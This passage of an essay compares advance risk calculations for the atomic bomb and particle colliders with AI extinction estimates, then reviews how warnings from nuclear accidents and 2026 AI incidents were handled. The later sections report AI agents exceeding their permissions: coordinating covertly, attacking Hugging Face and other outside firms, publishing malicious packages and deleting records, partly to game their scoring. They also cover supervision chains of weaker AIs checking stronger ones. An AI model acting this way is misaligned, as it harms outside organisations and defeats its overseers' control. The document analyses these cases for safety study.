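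Even with thresholds, someone has to make these choices. Bores and colleagues want AI companies to coordinate until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems. In their statement, they don't explain how to measure this or who would decide it had happened.

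## Whether the chance of catastrophe can be calculated in advance

To decide sensibly how much risk of extinction to accept, people need some idea of how large the risk is. Physicists have twice tried to work out beforehand whether something they were building could destroy the world, first with the atomic bomb and later with particle colliders. Some AI researchers now want developers to do the same. The physicists had well-tested theories that they could check against observations of stars, but they still made mistakes in judging the risk.

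### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the air. If the air became hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat more air and fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe recalled working on the problem and finding such a reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later did better calculations at Los Alamos. By the time of Trinity, the first bomb test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether the air would catch fire, but Bethe had no doubt that it would not.

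The detailed calculation that people cite today is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, a year after Trinity. It came too late to clear the test, though popular accounts often treat it as the calculation that did. The earlier work may have been rougher. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. But he was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to play up the earlier uncertainty.

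A nuclear reaction in air, like a fire, spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. The heat comes from fusing nitrogen. At the temperatures needed for fusion, electrons break loose from their atoms. The nuclei pass energy to these electrons, which give it off as radiation whenever a nucleus deflects them. Most of this radiation escapes through the air without heating it, and this is the main way the reaction loses energy.

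Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that any two nuclei that collided hard enough would fuse. They also assumed that each reaction released as much energy as the most energetic of the common reactions, and that all of this energy stayed in the air nearby.

Even on these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The "safety factor", meaning losses divided by gains, was enormous in cooler air but shrank as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6. This figure is a ratio of energies, and the report does not convert it into a probability.

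The margin of 1.6 applies at a temperature of over 100 billion degrees, while Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb heated the surrounding air or water to about 1 million. The hot region would also have had to be a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to hold the fast particles that would carry the reaction forward. Heating that much air to the danger point would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. About one kilogram of plutonium fissioned at Trinity. Electrons in a region that size would also lose extra energy to the light passing through it, which provided a further margin.

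The report nevertheless ends by leaving open a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some less simple way. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and good experiments were lacking. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory did some of that work in 1979. They calculated that, to ignite, the oceans would need about 20 times as much deuterium as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

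Bethe found separate evidence in the stars, which are rich in the main elements of air and water and whose centres he put at 20 million degrees. If those elements reacted readily at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up or would shine much more brightly. He called this evidence supplementary because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars were themselves based on theory. He also insisted on a fresh examination before anyone tested an improved bomb.

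### Compton's three in a million

The most famous number in this story, "approximately three in one million", seems to have no calculation behind it. It comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, in which Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been higher than this, but calculation had shown it to be slightly lower.

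Many later accounts, including Horgan's, give the figure as one in three million. Three in a million is about one in 333,000, so the misquoted risk is one-ninth of the one Buck reported.

Bethe rejected both versions. In reply to a physicist who had repeated Buck's figure, he wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and he believed Compton had never seen the calculations.

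Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that Compton apparently never corrected the article, although it portrayed him as willing to gamble with everyone's lives, and infers that he probably did say something like what it reported. But LA-602 contains no estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent enquired in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

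The most likely explanation is that three in a million was the risk Compton would accept, and that somebody later mistook it for a calculated result. The limit was not especially strict. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to an average of about 7,000 deaths.

### Cosmic rays and particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek, while dismissing fears that RHIC would make a black hole, mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that it might make strangelets. These are hypothetical specks of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. In the worst case, a strangelet would convert every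 nucleus it touched until it consumed the Earth. Wilczek called that outcome "not plausible", but the press reported it, and the laboratory's director asked him and three other physicists to review the danger.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, found that a strangelet disaster required four things, and considered each unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable, even very small lumps of it would have to last, a collision would have to produce one, and the lump would have to be negatively charged so that it attracted nuclei.

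They also looked for evidence in cosmic rays, the fast particles that arrive from space. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without turning the Moon into strange matter, whereas RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

The comparison is imperfect because the products of a cosmic-ray collision fly off at great speed and might break up before they could do harm, while a collider smashes two beams head-on, so its products may be almost at rest. The reviewers had to make assumptions about how strangelets form and move to derive a limit on the risk at RHIC from the Moon's survival. Depending on those assumptions, the limit ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000 over the collider's lifetime.

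Kent thought the reviewers had misjudged what such limits meant. With 6 billion people alive, a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the Earth amounts to 60,000 expected deaths. The reviewers' first draft, written before they tightened the figures, had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase and explained that they relied mainly on theory. Kent also stressed that these risk figures are upper bounds, meaning the largest risk that the evidence can't exclude, and that the true risk may be zero.

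The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva prompted similar fears. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays, colliding at equal or higher energies, had already carried out the equivalent of the LHC's whole experimental programme about 100,000 times on the Earth and a billion times on the Sun.

A tiny black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, but a white dwarf or neutron star is dense enough to stop it. If such black holes were stable and dangerous, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, yet astronomers still see many of them. This argument was a backup, because according to the accepted theory, any black hole small enough for the LHC to make would evaporate almost at once.

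### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some physicists have given extremely small figures for these risks. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, spoke in a lecture of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. But the chance that a physicist has made a mistake somewhere is far greater than that.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this problem in a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

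*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

A safety report provides only *P*(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The second half of the formula is the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe in that case. The first row below is the example Ord and his co-authors give, and the others vary it:

| | Report's estimate | Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall chance |
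|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| A far smaller estimate | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| A far more reliable argument | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 500 million |
| A high estimate | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 10% |

In the first row, the possibility of a flaw in the argument makes the risk a thousand times higher than the report's estimate. Reducing that estimate to 1 in 10⁴⁰ would barely change the overall figure, while making the argument more reliable would lower it a great deal. For a risk of 10 per cent, a small chance of error hardly matters.

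An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was far too low because of a gap in theory: nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The Castle Bravo bomb's designers understood the physics but left a reaction out of their model. An arithmetic error led to the loss of a spacecraft in 1999, when one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

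Such errors are common enough to matter. One study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers deserve retraction, after adjusting for how closely different journals are checked. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in one of the arguments for RHIC's safety. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one.

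The RHIC case did contain a mistake, because its argument from the Earth's survival did not account for the bias later called the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), when the collider had been running for five years. They used the date of the Earth's formation to correct for the bias and concluded that the risk from colliders was below 1 in a trillion a year. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this correction contained a fundamental error, and that the Earth's age cannot be used to infer how often planets are destroyed. If he is right, an error remained after both the original review and the attempted correction.

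The least certain number in the formula is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. A flawed proof that a bridge is safe doesn't make the bridge likely to collapse. Someone could set this chance at 1 in 1,000 for any activity, even dropping a pencil, and make it look alarming. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a plausible way for a pencil to end the world, so dropping it is no more dangerous than holding on to it. That seems right, but it means that using the formula requires a judgement about what is plausible. For the LHC, they thought that the chance would have to be below 0.15 per cent, even on generous assumptions, and that nobody had shown that it was.

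Independent arguments are the best remedy, but they must not share an assumption, just as a reactor's backup generators must not share a weakness. The LHC review came close to this, because the survival of stars would still be reassuring if the theory that black holes evaporate were wrong. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and appointing a "red team" to argue that the danger is real.

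### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

In 2025 Max Tegmark, the physicist who had worked with Bostrom on collider risk, proposed that AI companies should calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one. He calls this probability the Compton constant, although nobody seems to have calculated Compton's figure. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying that it isn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". His own estimate of the probability was 90 per cent.

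Tegmark and three of his students studied whether weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. They treated supervision as a contest and rated each side's skill the way chess players are rated. The contests included a debate, a war game, a game of social deception and a search for hidden flaws in code. The researchers then modelled a chain of supervision, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

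They calculated the results for a gap of 400 rating points between the first supervisor and the final system. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91 per cent of the points. The best chains failed about 90 per cent of the time in the war game and the code search, but 48 per cent in the debate.

A figure like 90 per cent applies only if developers build a system much more capable than its supervisors and rely on this kind of supervision to control it, and if a defeat in the contest corresponds to a real loss of control. It does not include the probability that anyone will build such a system. The results also vary widely between contests, and nobody knows which contest most resembles supervising a superintelligence.

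The same formula for flawed arguments applies here, but it lowers the estimate instead of raising it, because the estimate starts very high. If there is an even chance that the model is a poor guide, and the risk would then be 10 per cent, the overall estimate falls from 90 per cent to 50. Tegmark's calculation is still more useful than a bare opinion, because other researchers can change its assumptions and run it again.

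### What forecasters and AI researchers expect

Most estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are judgements made without a model. The most careful attempt to collect such judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear policy, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They exchanged arguments and competed for prizes.

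The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. These are the median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100:

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that superforecasters put the total chance of extinction from all causes at 1 per cent, and experts put it at 6 per cent. Both groups ranked AI as the most likely of these three to cause extinction, but their estimates of that chance differed by a factor of eight.

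The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a large disaster. They put the chance of an event that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 4 per cent for nuclear war and about 2 per cent for AI. Dividing their extinction estimates by these figures suggests that they expected roughly 1 in 50 nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with nearly 1 in 5 AI catastrophes. Even the more sceptical group, then, seems to have thought that an AI catastrophe would be unusually hard to survive.

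Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers had expected discussion to bring the experts' and superforecasters' views closer together, but it barely did. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI, and discusses why the experts' much higher estimates did so little to change the superforecasters' views.

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers, which the institute reviews in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Participants underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the median superforecaster had expected in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. This is a good reason to trust the superforecasters' record less on AI, but it doesn't show that the experts were right about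 extinction. Across all the questions, the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy and how worried they were.

A larger survey shows how unreliable such estimates are. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked other respondents for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and the median answer was 10 per cent. The second figure should be lower than the first, because it covers only one of the ways the outcome could occur.

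People inside AI companies have since given higher figures. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his September post, in which he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" to align a superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that Hubinger considers the current risks low, so his estimate depends on systems that do not exist yet.

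Hubinger's figure covers ten years and the tournament's figures cover 78. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, his figure comes to at least 1 per cent a year, about 27 times the experts' rate and over 200 times the superforecasters'. An even spread is a simplification, but the gap is too large for the different periods to explain.

Other well-known estimates differ even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates of 99.99 per cent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of the estimates refer to extinction, and others include a collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Hinton says people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate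 breaks containment* (2026), people inside AI laboratories may use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

A gut feeling may still be the best evidence available. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and they were right. However, they had evidence of damaged seals from earlier flights and a physical reason to expect worse damage in cold weather. Hubinger has evidence of misaligned behaviour in existing models, but he has to extrapolate much further from it.

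### Why physics gave a bound and AI gives opinions

To judge whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, Teller and his colleagues only had to calculate whether burning air would gain energy faster than it lost it. They knew from established physics which gains and losses to include. AI researchers have not agreed on a comparable quantity to calculate. They can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, but they don't know what rate of misbehaviour, at what level of capability, would lead to a loss of control.

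The physicists could also exaggerate every danger and still reach a reassuring answer, because there is a physical limit to how much energy a nitrogen nucleus can release. If someone exaggerates every danger from a future AI system, by assuming that it is hostile and more capable than all its overseers, they can only conclude that it would defeat them. Testers of AI control can simulate hostility by telling a model to cause harm. They can't safely test a model that is more capable than all its overseers, so they learn only whether their safeguards stop the models they have.

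Natural events also give us no way to estimate the risk from superintelligence. Cosmic rays had collided with stars for billions of years before anyone built a collider, but we have observed no superintelligence anywhere. Tegmark and Bostrom warned that their bound did not apply to disasters that only new technology makes possible. Without natural trials, reactor engineers can use the failure rates of pumps and valves, and sceptics about AI can count earlier fears. Neither method gives a rate of catastrophe for a machine that plans.

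A theory that predicted a model's aims from its training would do the most to change this. To be convincing, it would have to predict how new models behave in situations their developers had not tried, including when the models' inputs suggest that nobody is watching. Researchers would also need to know how the theory could fail as models become more capable, just as Bethe asked for a new check before each improved bomb.

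Developers could set more modest bounds on the risk sooner. A developer might show that a particular model can't run without the company's own computers, or that it lacks a skill that every known route to takeover requires. Several such arguments, each based on different evidence, could justify a low estimate of one model's risk over a limited period, but they would provide little evidence about its successors.

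New data may change opinions less than people hope. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent. The best short-term test in the study was whether outside evaluators would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

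Decisions don't always require the estimates to agree. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is more than a thousand times the risk that Compton supposedly refused to exceed, and it amounts to about 31 million expected deaths in today's population. No government would approve a collider with that risk. AI offers much larger benefits than a collider, including some that could save lives, and the 0.38 per cent covers the whole technology over decades, so the two don't call for the same limit. But calling the danger negligible would require an estimate far below that of the sceptical superforecasters.

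Kent concluded from the argument over RHIC that people should agree on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, and that experts with no stake in it should help judge whether it meets the limit. At Brookhaven, physicists and administrators chose the standard themselves when the machine was nearly ready. AI companies that calculated their own Compton constants would have the same conflict of interest, with far more money at stake.

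## Whether smaller failures give warning in time

When people can't calculate a risk beforehand, they usually learn its size from failures. Aviation and nuclear power became safer largely in this way, because each accident left people who could work out its cause. AI can become safer this way only if systems fail on a small scale before any fails on a scale nobody could recover from, and if people correct the cause in between.

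People also have to watch the failures that share a cause with the disaster they fear. In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, causing an explosion that killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates, which mostly reflected falls, cuts and similar accidents, for a sign that it was preventing explosions.

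### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that it had received the signal to close. The operators thought it had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. They cut back the emergency cooling because another instrument misled them into thinking the system held too much water, and about half the core melted.

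Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, and the operators made the same mistake. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, so it escaped serious damage. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, warned in a memo that the same events at full power could uncover the core. The company had still not passed his advice on to the plants when Three Mile Island's core melted.

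The Three Mile Island accident killed no one, but it frightened the industry and led to major reforms. Regulators demanded better control rooms, training and emergency plans. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and circulates reports of failures. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American plants fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one a year by the early 1990s. But vigilance can fade, and in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure.

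On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They had let the reactor's power fall too low and withdrawn most of the control rods to raise it. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods' graphite tips briefly sped up the reaction, and the reactor exploded. About 30 people died within months. A United Nations report in 2005 estimated that the radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000.

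Soviet engineers had seen both of Chernobyl's weaknesses before the accident. A similar reactor near Leningrad had become unstable at low power in 1975 and damaged some of its fuel. In 1983, tests at Ignalina in Lithuania showed that inserting the rods could increase the power. The designers planned changes, but they had not been made at Chernobyl, and the operators there did not know about the danger. The Soviet government admitted the accident two days after the explosion, when radiation had already set off an alarm at a Swedish power plant.

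### Nuclear close calls

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small signalling charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow and carried a nuclear torpedo that the Americans didn't know about. By some accounts, the captain thought war had begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

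On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as launches. Six weeks later NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet forces put some nuclear-armed aircraft on alert. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not really feared an attack. A later review found that they might have, and historians still disagree about how close the danger was.

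| Warning | What people did with it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, but the story of B-59's torpedo stayed secret | Eight months for the hotline, 40 years for the submarine story |
| Leningrad, 1975, and Ignalina, 1983 | Soviet officials kept most operators in the dark | No adequate repair before Chernobyl |
| Davis-Besse, 1977 | The manufacturer did not pass on its engineer's warning | No change before Three Mile Island |
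| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The industry and its regulator reformed training and oversight | Nine months to found INPO, most of a decade to give plants their own simulators |
| False alarm and Able Archer, 1983 | The Soviet Union hid the alarm, and American analysts at first dismissed the fear of attack | Until the 1990s for the alarm, seven years for the American review (public in 2015) |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Governments agreed to notify each other of accidents, and engineers modified the other reactors | Five months for the treaty, six years for international experts to correct their account of the cause |

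Accidents that the public could see led to the first reforms within months, while near misses that officials or companies could keep to themselves led to little until something worse happened. Even people who know about a near miss may draw the wrong lesson. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who learned of a near miss often treated it as a success and then took more risk.

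### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island for the presidential commission that investigated it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he developed a general theory that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely ruins another.

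Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. The partial meltdown at the Fermi 1 reactor in 1966 began when a metal plate that engineers had added as a late safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Perrow concluded that people should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because no amount of learning would make them safe enough.

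Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley disagreed. They studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and a nuclear plant, all of which ran complex, dangerous operations with very few accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, backup systems and a habit of reporting mistakes. On an American carrier, for example, even a junior sailor can stop flight operations if something looks wrong.

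Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and found more support for Perrow. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots started their nuclear-armed fighters, thinking war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. Sagan also found that military organisations had strong reasons to play down such events, so they learned less from them than the optimists would expect.

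Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that Perrow's categories were too vague to test, and that Three Mile Island didn't even fit them, because managers could have prevented it by acting on the warning from Davis-Besse. If Perrow is right about a technology, small failures show that it is too dangerous to use, whereas Hopkins's argument implies that people can learn from them what to repair. The AI incidents of 2026 contain evidence for both views.

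### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any of its models. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and offline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

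The agents had already found a way to produce the answers to their exercises, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They were wrong about the check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part. One paused because it recognised that attacking an outside company was unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted "GO".

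OpenAI staff had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the agents' first message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July agents had made another board. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and by then agents had also taken control of a group of the company's research computers.

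Agents on separate exercises combined in the sort of unplanned interaction that Perrow described. But OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of agents in much of its other work and had not extended this to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though this may be optimistic because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Still, people had an early warning and a partly suitable safeguard and used neither, much as Hopkins said of Three Mile Island.

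METR's inquiry had limits. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and mainly examined the week of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

### The intrusions by other companies' models

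OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In August the company found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January.

All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. According to Anthropic's fuller assessment in September:

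- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

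In July Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning treated their surroundings as simulated. By September it had revised that assessment. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had coordinated or tried to hide what they did.

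CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar incident (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Four leading developers were affected within months, so one company's carelessness is not enough to explain the pattern. All four were training agents to persist at difficult tasks and testing them with reduced safeguards.

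### From "warning shot" to lawsuit

Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives demanded more details within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure. The company called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

On 3 September Bores and colleagues, who sponsored state AI laws, used the same phrase in calling for limits on the pace of development. They asked the companies to act at once rather than wait for legislation, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

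Five days later Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) quotes him saying that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

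*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, called for slower progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know the call was a bid to shape regulation in their own favour.

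Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Altman also said that progress would remain rapid. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution pointed out that such audits remain voluntary and under the companies' control until the terms are settled and public. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

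INPO shows that an industry can police itself after a serious accident, but it had advantages that AI companies lack. A federal regulator backed it, and insurers required utilities to belong. The utilities mostly served separate regions, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. They also believed that another meltdown anywhere could close all their plants. AI companies share some of that fear, but they compete directly with one another.

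California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, the state argues that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate protection. The case could force OpenAI to release evidence that it would not otherwise publish, but it could also make other companies more reluctant to report incidents that nobody else has noticed.

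### Learning, or falling behind

The hopeful reading of the incidents is that the industry is learning from failures as aviation did. The incidents did limited damage, and one company's disclosure led others to look for the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and testing, let outside investigators in and changed their procedures. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In Anthropic's simulation of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

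The companies have also found part of the cause. In training, developers reward a model when it completes a task, so a badly designed task can teach it to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Developers can try to fix a known cause, as reactor engineers could with the sticking valve.

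On a more pessimistic reading, the misbehaviour is growing faster than people can correct it. Anthropic had been filtering out flawed training tasks for over a year, but by the spring of 2026 cheating and configuration errors were "outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". Anthropic froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks then in use. Reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The July incidents then exposed a gap in testing by outside partners, an area the effort had largely missed. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

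The delays in detection also support the more pessimistic reading. More than seven weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access at OpenAI, on 26 May, and the alert that exposed the break-in. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Models can improve a great deal in a few months, as the Zero Energy results showed.

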